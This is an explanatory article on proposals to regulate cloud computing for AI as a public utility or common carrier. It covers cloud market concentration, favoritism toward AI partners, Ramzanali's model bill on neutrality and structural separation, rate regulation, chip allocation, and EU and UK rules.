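# Public Utility and Common Carrier Regulation of Cloud Computing for AI

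## Public utility law and why it is proposed for cloud computing

Proposals for public utility and common carrier regulation of cloud computing would put the largest cloud companies under the kind of law that governs railroads, telephone networks and electricity suppliers. A common carrier must serve all who ask, on reasonable and equal terms. Cloud companies rent out computing power, and most leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train and run their models on rented machines. Amazon, Microsoft and Google earn most of the revenue from this business. All three also develop their own AI models and have invested in other AI developers, so an AI developer often rents its machines from a competitor or a competitor's investor.

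One proposed remedy, structural separation, would forbid a company from owning both a cloud and an AI model developer. Without restricting ownership, governments could also regulate cloud companies' prices, require them to serve every customer on equal terms, or offer publicly provided computing capacity. Some scholars want these measures instead of separation, others want them alongside it, and critics reject both approaches.

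### The AI stack and who owns the cloud

Analysts often describe the AI supply chain as a stack in which each layer depends on those below it. Chips are at the bottom, followed by cloud computing, AI models, and applications such as chatbots. The cloud layer includes infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is rented processing, storage and networking; platform as a service (PaaS), which is rented tools for running one's own software; and software as a service, which is finished programs that customers use over the internet, such as web email. Most proposals would regulate IaaS and PaaS. The line between those two has long been blurry, according to *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a plan for federal legislation, and analysts usually count them together.

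Ramzanali put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at two thirds of the market for IaaS, PaaS and private cloud (capacity reserved for a single customer). Newer figures are slightly lower. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* puts their share of spending at 61% in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% in 2025. For the third quarter of 2026, Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reported Synergy's figures as 26% for Amazon, 19% for Microsoft and 16% for Google, a total of 61% of a $168 billion quarterly market.

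For comparison, Ramzanali reports that the top three firms hold 35% of US commercial banking, 63% of passenger air travel and 68% of fixed broadband. The cloud is about as concentrated as the airlines, and US regulators stopped setting air fares decades ago, so this level of concentration does not by itself justify utility regulation. The top three cloud firms' combined share has held steady, but Amazon lost three points in a year and Google gained three. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI, entered the ranking with 3%. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and CoreWeave, a newer cloud company that specializes in AI, had 2% each. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many of the newcomers would struggle to make a profit and that he expected consolidation.

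The number of chips, like revenue, is one measure of who owns the cloud. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI calls all five hyperscalers, a word that more often means the largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In the policy debate, *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (Goodman, 2026) cites the estimate as the share of four companies, excluding Meta, but the total includes Meta's chips.

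The difference matters because Meta has no cloud division, so a rule about cloud services might not cover its chips. The other four companies rent out only some of theirs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides their use of computing power into rental to outside customers, work by their own AI laboratories, and AI features in products such as search and advertising, but it could not determine which use is the largest. The 71% figure therefore measures control over AI hardware, and the companies' share of the rental market could be quite different. The dependence of the leading independent laboratories on rented computing power is clearer. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

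### The law of networks, platforms and utilities

In their 2022 textbook *Networks, Platforms, and Utilities*, the legal scholars Morgan Ricks, Ganesh Sitaraman, Shelley Welton and Lev Menand treat the older rules for transport, energy, telecommunications and banking as a single field, which they call the law of networks, platforms and utilities, or NPU law. In *AI as a Public Utility*, Sitaraman (2026) restates the framework with AI in mind. He points out that the field once included grain elevators, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths who shod horses, and that lawmakers never had a mechanical test for what belonged in it but reasoned by analogy, looking for a family resemblance.

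NPU businesses have three main features in common. They supply an input to many other activities, as freight railroads do, which hardly anyone wants for their own sake. They tend to sell services rather than goods, and something about the business limits competition.

The second feature is that customers cannot resell the service. A buyer who is overcharged for grain can buy it from another of the seller's customers instead, but nobody can resell a rail journey that has already taken place. A company that sells a service can therefore charge two customers different prices, or turn one of them away, without resale letting them get around its decision. Sitaraman regards this as a source of social and economic power.

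As for limits on competition, Sitaraman lists four kinds:

- natural monopoly or oligopoly, where one firm or a few can efficiently serve the whole demand
- network effects, where a service gains value as more people use it
- functional monopoly, where a firm has certain customers to itself, for instance because leaving would cost them too much
- a need for interconnection, where firms must link up with one another for the service to work, as postal services do across borders

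Lawmakers regulated these businesses for several reasons. Sitaraman puts some under industrial policy: building infrastructure across a whole territory, keeping it reliable, and preventing competition so destructive that service collapses. Others concern fair commercial practice, which means preventing high prices, poor quality and favoritism between similar customers. The rest are social, such as providing universal access and protecting democracy from concentrated private wealth. Much of this law protects businesses from other businesses, and some of it is meant to make an industry grow faster. For that reason, Sitaraman objects to the common view of regulation as a contest between companies and consumers, or as an obstacle to innovation.

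No single blueprint covered every industry. Legislators and regulators chose from a set of tools:

- An open access duty obliges a provider to serve all comers, with limited exceptions.
- A nondiscrimination duty obliges it to give similarly situated customers, including its own affiliates, the same price and quality of service.
- Interoperability rules oblige providers to make their systems work together.
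- Rate regulation gives a regulator control of prices, usually so that they cover costs and a fair return on investment.
- Structural separation forbids one company to own two specified lines of business.
- A public option is a service that government provides beside private ones.

The list includes separation because Ricks, Sitaraman, Welton and Menand count it as part of utility law, although other people sometimes present utility regulation as the moderate alternative to breaking companies up. *After the AI Crash*, a March 2026 paper on what Congress should do if AI investment collapses, recommends both utility-style rules and a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that split commercial from investment banking. The paper comes from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research center that Sitaraman directs. Ramzanali, who also works there, puts separation first among his proposals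 and neutrality second.

The comparison between computing and utilities is much older than the cloud, which Amazon launched in 2006. *The Network Utility* (Werbach, 2011) traces it to the 1960s, when engineers expected people to draw computing power from a central "computer utility" over telephone lines. In 1964 Martin Greenberger predicted that such a service might be as common by 2000 as the telephone. A few years later the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, considered the question and chose to keep data processing separate from the regulated telephone business. Werbach thinks the computer industry's success over the next forty years proved that decision wise, but that the cloud has revived the old questions. He asked the commission to look at four topics, which were connectivity, robustness, the integrity of customers' data, and transparency, and did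 not include price control.

### How well the cloud fits

Cloud computing fits the first feature well. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), lists transportation, finance and health care among the sectors that depend on cloud companies. It also cites a survey of startups in which none ran its own hosting hardware. Ramzanali adds that cloud failures have grounded flights and halted government services. For AI developers, computing power is close to decisive. One cloud company in the FTC study wrote that the amount of computing power available for training is the main constraint on the quality of results.

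Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably does not go to the frontier laboratories, and that a good part of it is never offered for rent. When Google uses its own chips to improve search results, for example, those chips are an input only to Google's own activities. A duty to serve all comers plainly applies to capacity that a company offers for rent. The feature test does not settle the harder question of whether that duty should also apply to capacity the company keeps for itself.

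Cloud computing also seems to have the second feature, because it is a service in the ordinary sense. A customer rents an hour on a machine, and the hour is gone once it has passed. But this feature matters because buyers of a service cannot resell it, and cloud computing fits that description less well. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents computing power from smaller clouds and rents it out again to its own customers. Customers with enough money can also buy the underlying hardware. Haranas (2026) reported in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* that sales of complete systems built around the TPU, Google's own AI chip, contributed meaningfully to the company's cloud growth. Epoch AI lists Anthropic among the companies planning to buy such chips in large numbers. A company of that size can buy hardware instead of renting it, but a startup with ten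 employees cannot.

The limits on competition are where the argument gets difficult, and the four kinds come out very differently.

Advocates usually lead with natural oligopoly. *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) cites economies of scale and data centers that cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. Epoch AI puts the world's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. But a natural oligopoly requires more than high costs. A few firms must be able to meet the whole demand more cheaply than many could, and the recent record counts somewhat against this. The market doubled in eight quarters, and new companies established themselves in it while the leader lost share. Unlike a second set of railroad tracks between two towns, which is mostly waste, a second data center adds capacity that customers are waiting for. The advocates' case would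 be stronger if the consolidation Dinsdale expects took place.

Cloud computing has weak network effects. A bank does not get more from its rented servers when a hospital rents some too. A popular cloud does attract more compatible software and more engineers who know how to use it, but these indirect effects are much weaker than those of the telephone network, which is useless to a lone subscriber. The need for interconnection is also weak, because one cloud can serve a customer without a link to any other. Links between clouds would make it easier for customers to split work between them or to leave one, so they are a possible remedy for lock-in.

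Functional monopoly fits cloud computing best, and the evidence for it is fairly solid. According to Ramzanali, clouds differ in their programming languages, interfaces and tools, so a customer who moves has to rebuild part of its software. Large datasets also take a long time to transfer, and providers charge egress fees for moving data out. The FTC staff found that partnership agreements can also add contractual barriers, including exclusivity. A company that could choose among several clouds when it signed up may therefore have only one practical option three years later. The biggest AI developers are less exposed because OpenAI and Anthropic both rent from more than one provider.

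Because the test works by resemblance, a mixed result does not disqualify the cloud. But the test is loose enough to include blacksmiths, so it is a weak guide to which industries to regulate. It is more useful for choosing among the regulatory tools. Natural monopoly is the classic argument for rate regulation, but it is doubtful that the cloud is one. Lock-in is a reason for rules that make leaving easier and for duties of equal treatment toward customers who cannot leave. The goals of the law support the same choice of tools. An industry that doubles in two years needs little help to build at scale, so the first group of goals is relevant mainly to reliability, and the strongest complaint against the cloud companies is about fair commercial practice.

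### Favoritism toward partners

Nie and colleagues compare the cloud with the railroads before regulation, when Standard Oil secretly received rebates of up to 50% while farmers paid the full rate. They say cloud companies now supply favored AI laboratories with huge amounts of computing power free or at steep discounts.

The best evidence on this comes from an FTC study of three partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers. In January 2024 the agency ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to supply information, using a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. By the time the staff published their report a year later, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion.

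The staff found that the partnerships gave AI developers, to varying degrees, discounted access to computing resources. In return, the cloud companies received equity, shares of revenue and, in some cases, exclusive or preferential treatment. They also gained access to information about their partners' models, finances and customers, which they could use to build competing products. The developers had to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's own cloud, which the staff called circular spending.

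It is therefore well established that some customers get preferential prices, but less clear whether this is discrimination in the legal sense. A nondiscrimination duty protects customers who are similarly situated, and a very large buyer can fairly expect a lower price. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026, and few startups are in a comparable position. The circular deals make the comparison harder. When a cloud company buys shares in a developer and sells it computing power in the same deal, an outsider cannot easily tell how much of the discount reflects volume and how much is part of the price of the shares.

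A cloud company can favor a partner by giving it earlier access to servers as well as lower prices. The FTC staff cite press reports from 2023 that AI chips were so scarce at times that some developers waited months for servers. In a shortage, earlier access can be worth more than a discount. Ramzanali, in the talk *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, says that cloud companies do give companies they have invested in priority over startups, and that this harm "isn't theoretical". The FTC staff wrote more cautiously that the partnerships might make a cloud company more likely to consider limiting other developers' access to computing power, and listed this as something to watch. They took no position on whether any company had acted illegally, and their evidence from the companies ended in September 2024. Favoritism in access is plausible, and the incentive for it is clear, but there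 is less public evidence for it than for favoritism in prices.

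## Equal access, published prices and rate control for cloud providers

Standard Oil received secret rebates from railroads it did not own. A law forbidding railroads to own refineries would not have stopped those deals, whereas a duty to charge every shipper the same published rate applied to them directly. Similarly, a cloud company that neither owns an AI laboratory nor holds shares in one could still sell scarce chips cheaply to a single big customer and make everyone else wait. This is the best argument for regulating access to the cloud and leaving ownership as it is.

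Such rules can take a long time to work. Congress imposed them on railroads in the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, but rebates were still common enough in 1903 that it passed a second law against them. Nie and colleagues credit standardized accounting and open rate schedules with ending the secret deals, though this took decades.

Access rules would at least disrupt the companies less than separation. Amazon's cloud division earns 66% of the company's profits, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, and Microsoft's cloud business brings in 63% of its revenue. Congress could hardly reunite the companies if a split turned out badly, but it can amend a pricing rule. Sitaraman adds that utility law tries to keep a service reliable and fairly priced to encourage investment in the businesses that use it. For the cloud, those businesses include most AI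 startups.

Sitaraman asks which layers of the AI stack warrant regulation and which tools suit each layer. Earlier, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) treated nondiscrimination, open access and rate regulation as one group of tools among several. Ramzanali, who also wants separation, thinks his policies would work best together but that each would work alone, so the access rules can fairly be judged on their own.

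### Why supporters want a statute

US antitrust law already forbids monopolization, so a developer that a cloud company refused to serve could sue, but it would probably lose. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of AT&T complained that Verizon had been slow to fill AT&T's orders for access to Verizon's local telephone network, which made AT&T's service worse. The Supreme Court held that even a monopolist generally has no antitrust duty to share its facilities with rivals, though it allowed for narrow exceptions. It also doubted that judges were fit to set the price and terms of a forced sale.

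Five years later, in *Pacific Bell v. linkLine*, independent internet providers alleged a price squeeze. They said AT&T charged them so much for wholesale lines that they could not match its retail price. The Court held that a company with no antitrust duty to sell to its rivals has no duty to sell at a price that leaves them a margin.

In *Trinko*, Verizon's duty to share its network came from the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and no comparable statute covers the cloud. Regulators had already enforced the Act, and Verizon had paid $3 million to the US Treasury and $10 million to competitors over the failures at issue in the case.

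A cloud customer would be in a slightly better position than AT&T was. The Court stressed that Verizon had never sold that kind of access voluntarily, while cloud companies rent to the public every day. If a cloud company suddenly cut off a developer and lost money by doing so, the developer's case might fit one of the exceptions. A complaint about high prices or a long queue probably would not, and developers are more likely to have those complaints.

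### Equal treatment in the sample bill

Ramzanali's 2025 plan includes a model bill. Section 102, on neutrality, would bar any company that sells IaaS or PaaS from discriminating among similarly situated users in access, price or quality of service. This would apply even to users that the cloud company owns, has invested in or partners with, so Amazon would have to treat Anthropic like any comparable customer.

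The section then bans a number of practices outright:

- committed-spend discounts (lower prices in return for a promise to spend a set amount) and other volume discounts
- cloud credits and free trials
- bundles of cloud services with unrelated products
- favoring affiliates when capacity is scarce
- egress fees
- using private information about customers' cloud use for other business decisions

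Cloud companies would also have to publish all their prices, their policies on refusing service and their policies on who gets priority.

Section 103 would let a customer have its data sent to another provider without charge or undue delay. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that sets technical standards, would list the kinds of cloud product that must work together and update the list at least once a year. Ramzanali gives the example of a life science company that keeps its main systems with Amazon, analyzes its business on Microsoft's cloud, trains genomic models on CoreWeave's cheaper chips and runs the finished models on Google's.

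Section 103 would make data transfers free, but it would not cover the weeks or months that customers can spend rewriting software to leave. The cloud company would also have to recover the cost of these transfers, presumably through its general prices, so customers who stay would subsidize those who leave.

Section 102 is also weaker than a true common carrier rule. Ramzanali describes neutrality as a duty to serve all customers and treat them equally, but the bill forbids only discrimination among similar users. A cloud company that refused every customer wanting fewer than 1,000 chips would not clearly violate the section.

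Three of Ramzanali's drafting choices are open to stronger objections. He sets no minimum size for the companies covered, arguing that small businesses have no meaningful part in the market and that entrants should meet the same standards. But new clouds use free trials and credits to persuade customers to try them, so a ban on these offers would hurt a small entrant more than Amazon, whose services most engineers already know. A revenue threshold would avoid this.

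The plan exempts companies that run their own computing, and Ramzanali accepts that this leaves out Meta. Google is a harder case because it is a cloud company that also keeps chips for itself. The bill covers "users" that the cloud company owns but does not define the term, so it is unclear whether Google's own AI laboratory counts as a user. If it does not, Google could favor the laboratory by moving chips out of the rental business.

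The ban on volume discounts is the most doubtful of the three. A customer that commits to three years of steady use lets the cloud company build with less risk of idle machines, which saves money. The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, which restricts price discrimination in the sale of goods, allows a seller to defend a discount by showing that it reflects lower costs. A similar defense would suit cloud computing better than a flat ban, although someone would have to verify the companies' cost figures.

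Publishing prices can raise them when there are few sellers, because each can see at once when another cuts its price. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) found that ready-mixed concrete prices in Denmark rose by 15 to 20% within a year after the competition authority began publishing the prices buyers actually paid. This is one market, and concrete is much more uniform than cloud services, but the cloud market also has few large sellers.

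Enforcement would fall to the FTC, the Justice Department, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, who could recover triple damages. None of them supervises an industry day to day. The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* calls for a dedicated cloud regulator with audit powers, and Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, now want Congress to create an expert agency for technology. Courts can handle a ban on egress fees, but a specialist should decide which of 10,000 customers are similarly situated.

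### Controlling the price itself

A duty of equal treatment puts no limit on the price. A cloud company could charge everyone too much, its own AI laboratory included, because what the laboratory pays stays inside the company. Rate regulation deals with the level of prices. The sample bill leaves it out, though Narechania and Sitaraman include it among their tools. Regulators of electricity and gas companies traditionally work out how much a company may collect from its customers in a year:

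allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × asset base)

Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life. The asset base is the part of the investment that the company has not yet recovered, and the rate of return is what investors may earn on it.

In a hypothetical example that ignores taxes, a cloud company has $10 billion of assets, including 200,000 AI chips that customers use 70% of the time. Running costs are $1 billion a year, and the regulator allows an 8% return on assets. If the assets last five years, depreciation is $2 billion a year and the first-year return is $800 million, so allowed revenue is $3.8 billion. Customers use about 1.23 billion chip-hours a year, so the price is about $3.10 per chip-hour. If the assets last only three years, depreciation rises to $3.33 billion a year and the price to about $4.19.

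That assumption about server life changes the price by 35%, and nobody knows the right figure. Early in 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of change in AI, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half. Electricity regulators rarely face this problem on the same scale, because power lines last for decades.

The formula also works poorly when prices are falling. In the five-year version, the allowed price drops as the company recovers its investment, but only to about $2.58 in the fifth year. If newer chips can do the same work for half as much by then, customers will not pay $2.58 for the old ones. The regulator must either let the company take the loss, in which case investors will want a higher return next time, or put the loss on other customers.

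The regulator would also have to decide how to divide the cost of a data center that may serve outside customers, a search engine and the company's own AI laboratory on the same day. The company would have a strong incentive to assign the cost to the regulated part of its business.

For these reasons, and because the cloud is probably not a natural monopoly, full rate regulation seems unsuitable. The same arithmetic would be more useful for checking discounts. If long commitments raised the use of the chips in the example from 70% to 90%, the five-year price would fall from $3.10 to $2.41, so a discount of up to about 22% would reflect real savings. A 60% discount for an AI developer in which the cloud company holds shares would need another explanation.

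### Sharing out scarce chips

When chips are short, equal prices do not settle who gets them. Interstate oil pipelines, which are common carriers under federal law, have faced the same problem. When shippers ask to send more oil than a line can carry, the operator must divide the space by a published rule, a practice known as prorationing. Under the simplest rule, every shipper's request is cut by the same percentage. Many pipelines instead give most of the space to regular shippers in proportion to their past volumes and keep a share, often 10%, for newcomers.

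Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips and receives orders for 150,000. If it cuts every order by the same proportion, a developer that ordered 30,000 gets 20,000. A refinery that gets two thirds of the oil it ordered can still refine it. Training a large model is harder to divide, because it can tie up one closely connected group of chips for weeks or months. With a third fewer chips, the run takes roughly 50% longer, if the developer can adapt it at all, and a cut halfway through would be worse. Answering users' questions with a finished model is easier to divide, because each request is a small separate job.

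Equal cuts also encourage developers to exaggerate their orders. A developer that expects to get two thirds of its order will order 50 percent more than it needs. Allocating chips by past use avoids this but works poorly in a fast-growing industry, because the startups that need chips most urgently have the shortest record of use.

Long-term contracts are a better model for training. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate pipelines, has let companies building new lines promise up to about 90% of the space to shippers who sign long contracts. These shippers are protected from cuts. The company must offer the contracts publicly, on the same terms to everyone, and keep the rest of the space for shippers without contracts. A cloud company could sell capacity in a new data center the same way. Its AI partners would still get large blocks of chips for years at a time,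 but rivals would have had the chance to bid for them.

The sample bill forbids a company to favor its affiliates when supply is limited, but it sets no rule for dividing the supply. A policy of serving the largest orders first would apply equally to affiliates and other customers, but in practice it would favor the few developers that the cloud companies have already funded.

### Refusing dangerous customers

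The duty to serve all comers has never been absolute, so imposing it on cloud providers need not protect customers who should not have a lot of computing power, such as a criminal group automating cyberattacks. Sitaraman's *Deplatforming* (2023) traces rules for excluding customers through the history of American transportation, communications, energy and banking. Carriers could turn away people who would not pay, goods that endangered other cargo and passengers who threatened others, and they could refuse business when they were full.

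In some cases the government made the decision. A 1961 law against interstate gambling requires a telephone company to cut off a line when a law enforcement agency notifies it in writing that the customer is using the line for illegal betting information. The customer can challenge this in court.

Ramzanali's explanation of his bill limits the duty to customers who seek "lawful and reasonable use" of the cloud, but Section 102 omits those words. A court might decide that a criminal and a hospital are not similarly situated, and the requirement to publish policies on refusing service implies that some refusals are acceptable. But a cloud company that risks triple damages might still hesitate to cut off a suspicious customer. Section 102 could easily be amended to include the missing words.

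Section 203 would make the Commerce Department finish a rule it proposed in January 2024 that requires IaaS companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. It would also remove the proposal's requirement that the companies tell the government when a foreign customer trains a large AI model. The identity checks would not apply to Americans.

The word "reasonable" is difficult to apply. A cloud company that also builds AI models could cite safety when refusing to serve a rival laboratory, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether it was sincere. But a company with no discretion would have to serve a customer whose work is alarming but legal until the law changes. One possible solution, based on the gambling law, is to let the company suspend service in an emergency and have a public body decide quickly whether the suspension should stand.

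### The rules in Europe and Britain

Europe has gone further than the United States, mostly by making it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets customers switch with no more than two months' notice. The provider must normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is not technically feasible. From January 12, 2027, providers may not charge for switching, including egress fees. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had already dropped egress fees in early 2024 for customers who leave altogether.

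The Data Act is milder than the sample bill. Providers may still charge customers who use two clouds at once for the cost of moving data, which Section 103 of the bill would forbid. They may also charge penalties for ending a contract early. A customer with a large committed-spend contract can therefore move its data out for free and still face a large penalty for leaving early.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority finished an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of the UK market and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. It concluded that egress fees and technical barriers were harming competition, as was Microsoft's practice of charging more for its software on rival clouds. The authority imposed no new duties, but it recommended prioritizing investigations of both companies in early 2026 under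 a 2024 law that lets it write rules for individual firms.

The most important European case concerns the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes 22 obligations on "gatekeepers", the largest digital platforms. The usual test for gatekeepers includes a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU (de Streel, 2026, *EU Big Tech Laws*), which suits a social network much better than a service sold to businesses. The European Commission can also designate a service that fails this test, as it did with the iPad's operating system because customers were locked in.

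The European Commission opened an investigation of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in November 2025. On June 25, 2026, it preliminarily found that AWS and Azure should both be designated gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. Neither met the numerical thresholds, but the Commission pointed to lock-in and high switching costs. It also found that AI tools had become a deciding factor when businesses choose a cloud. TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人，亚马逊、微软面临更严格审查* (in Chinese) gives the fullest account.

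In October, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the decision was in draft. The Commission had still not designated AWS and Azure by December 6, when *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) cited a Reuters report that it would go ahead. The companies would have six months to comply after designation. Google's cloud is not part of the case.

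Designating a cloud provider as a gatekeeper would change less than the term implies. The DMA forbids gatekeepers to use their business customers' private data to compete with them, much as Section 102 would. But its requirement of fair and nondiscriminatory access, the closest it comes to common carriage, covers only app stores, search engines and social networks. The Commission seems to recognize this problem, since it opened a separate investigation into whether the DMA's obligations suit the cloud.

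De Streel concludes that the DMA and its companion law on online content may be an emerging form of public utility regulation, although nobody designed them as such. He argues partly that antitrust cases often last more than a decade and deal poorly with structural barriers, so the EU added rules that apply in advance. European regulators apply these rules alongside antitrust law, whereas the US Supreme Court in *Trinko* treated the existence of a regulator as a reason to limit antitrust enforcement.

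His conclusion fits app stores better than the cloud. European cloud customers have a right to leave their provider and may soon have some protection against a provider that competes with them, but they have no right to service on equal terms, and no regulator controls what they pay.

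## Whether access rules can replace separation, and whether either is needed

Access rules govern how a cloud company treats competing AI developers, but they don't remove its incentive to treat them badly, as separation does. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) calls nondiscrimination rules alone a potentially "second-best" answer to self-preferencing, where a company favors its own products.

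Their main worry is that equal treatment is harder to enforce than separation. A regulator enforcing separation only has to check whether a cloud company owns a forbidden business. Enforcing equal treatment means auditing prices and service, or waiting for complaints from customers who may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on. But Narechania and Sitaraman see the two remedies as complements, because a cloud company with no AI laboratory could still discriminate among its customers.

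### The argument for separation

Khan (2019), in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, makes the fullest case for separation. Khan, who later chaired the FTC, was writing about Amazon's marketplace, Google's search engine, Facebook and Apple's app store. She found six purposes behind past separations in American railroads, banking, television and telecommunications:

- removing conflicts of interest
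- stopping a company from using protected profits to enter new markets
- keeping the system resilient
- promoting diversity, for example in the media
- limiting concentrated power
- making the law easier to administer

Access rules deal mostly with the effects of conflicts of interest. They would not stop Amazon from using its cloud profits to fund AI models and sell them below cost for years, although independent laboratories can also cover losses with investors' money.

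Khan doubts that a nondiscrimination rule can work by itself. She considers a proposal for a special tribunal, modeled on one for American cable television. A channel that complains to the cable tribunal must show that it resembles the cable company's own channel, that it got worse treatment because it was unaffiliated, and that this seriously harmed its ability to compete. The cable tribunal has settled disputes in about half the time of comparable antitrust cases. But Khan argues that online platforms can discriminate more subtly than cable companies, and that small firms cannot afford to prove it and cannot risk retaliation. Even a rich company like Bloomberg waited more than two years for a final decision after it complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 2011 about where Comcast had placed its news channel.

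This argument applies only partly to the cloud. A developer can measure how fast its programs run and, under the sample bill, could read everyone's prices, but it cannot see who is ahead of it in the queue for new chips. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford lawyers and rent from several providers, while a startup may have one provider and no lawyers. The case for separation is therefore stronger for the allocation of scarce chips than for published prices, and stronger for startups than for the largest laboratories.

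### How an equal price can shut out a rival

Even if access rules were perfectly enforced, a cloud company could charge everyone the same price and still exclude competitors. In a hypothetical example, the company spends $2 to supply one chip for an hour and charges everyone $4, including its own AI laboratory. An AI service that uses the chip brings in $3 in revenue an hour. A competitor running that service would lose $1 an hour, while the cloud company would make $1 running it through its own laboratory, because the $4 the laboratory pays stays within the company.

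| Per chip-hour | Independent rival | Integrated company |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the AI service | $3 | $3 |
| Cost of computing | $4 | $2 |
| Profit or loss | −$1 | +$1 |

The company's laboratory also loses $1 on paper, but its cloud division makes $2 on the same hour. The company as a whole gains $1 and can continue indefinitely, while the rival loses money on every hour.

Yoo (2018) makes the same point about internet providers in *Common Carriage's Domain*, arguing that a parent company cares about its total profit, not which division earns it. Yoo, a critic of common carriage, agrees with the supporters of separation that equal treatment alone is weak, but disagrees with them about what should follow.

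The company has less reason to squeeze its rival than the table suggests. If every chip is busy, the company could sell each hour the laboratory uses to another customer, such as a bank, for $4. It gives up a profit of $2 to earn $1, so the squeeze costs it $1 an hour. Even with idle chips, it could rent to the rival for $3 and still make $1, though a duty of equal treatment would force it to offer everyone that price. Driving out the rival is profitable only if the laboratory can then win the rival's customers or raise prices. Squeezes are therefore more likely in a glut than in a shortage, when the greater danger is that the company will favor the laboratory in the queue.

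After separation, the cloud company's former laboratory would lose $1 an hour like its rival, and the company would gain nothing from driving either of them out. But the company could still charge $4 if enough customers were willing to pay.

A regulator could instead require the company's AI service to earn enough to cover the published cloud price. European competition law already treats some margin squeezes as illegal in their own right, and in 2010 the EU's highest court upheld a fine against Deutsche Telekom for one. This test would be hard to apply to AI because developers sell subscriptions as well as metered use. Many also sell below cost while they grow, so a loss would not prove that a company was trying to exclude rivals.

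### What a separation law would require

Section 101 of Ramzanali's sample bill would bar a company that sells IaaS or PaaS from owning, controlling or having a "beneficial interest" in a business that develops, sells or uses AI models, AI applications or software as a service. The company could keep AI that it uses only to improve how its cloud runs. Nobody could work for both the cloud company and the AI or software business at once, whether as a director, an employee or a contractor. The ban would take effect a year after enactment without any agency's decision, whereas some earlier bills in Congress would have let the FTC decide platform by platform.

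Under the bill's ban, Microsoft could not keep both its cloud and the online version of Office. Amazon's stores use AI, so Amazon would have to give up its cloud, as Ramzanali intends. The ban also covers beneficial interests, which include access to competitively sensitive information or the power to affect strategic decisions, so it could reach a partnership in which the cloud company holds few shares or none. Google's stake in Anthropic, which Ramzanali puts at 14%, is below the bill's 25% threshold for control, but it would still count as a beneficial interest if Google could see Anthropic's confidential plans.

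Ramzanali argues that shareholders might gain from the split. They would exchange one asset for another, and some companies that avoid Amazon's cloud because they compete with Amazon might start using it. That is possible, but none of the three companies has split voluntarily, which suggests that the gains are not clear.

The section has two weaknesses. It has no minimum size, so SpaceX, which has only just entered the cloud rankings, would have to give up either its cloud business or xAI. The bill also exempts companies that run computing only for themselves, so Google could comply by leaving the cloud market and keeping its chips for its own laboratory. That could leave fewer chips for rent, although the law is meant to improve access to them. Congress could prevent this by requiring companies to sell existing data centers as working cloud businesses.

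In 2025 the Open Markets Institute called for both remedies, along with public investment. A dedicated regulator would enforce open and equal access, and the dominant companies would have to divest their clouds. Divestiture is also meant to stop companies from using products such as operating systems to lock customers into their clouds. Rules about how a cloud provider treats its own customers can easily miss this, because the harm can fall on other providers' customers. Microsoft, for example, charges more for its software on rival clouds, a practice British regulators criticized.

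### The case for keeping companies whole

*The Cloud is Not a Railroad*, a post on the software developers' blog High Scalability, argues that no natural line divides a cloud platform from the services built on it, and that a company that controls the whole system can design the parts to work together. Its main example is Nitro, Amazon's combination of specialized hardware and software for running cloud services securely and quickly. The post argues that Amazon probably would not have invented Nitro if the law had confined the company to basic infrastructure.

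Nitro is a good argument against splitting the cloud layer itself, but Section 101 would let Amazon's cloud keep its hardware, its chip designers and its basic services. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that regulators might want to keep chips and cloud together to improve service. In that case, they would separate both from the layers above, so that developers of models and applications could still compete on equal terms. They also present access rules and public options as possible alternatives to separation at the cloud layer, and suggest a common interface to make it easier for developers to move between clouds.

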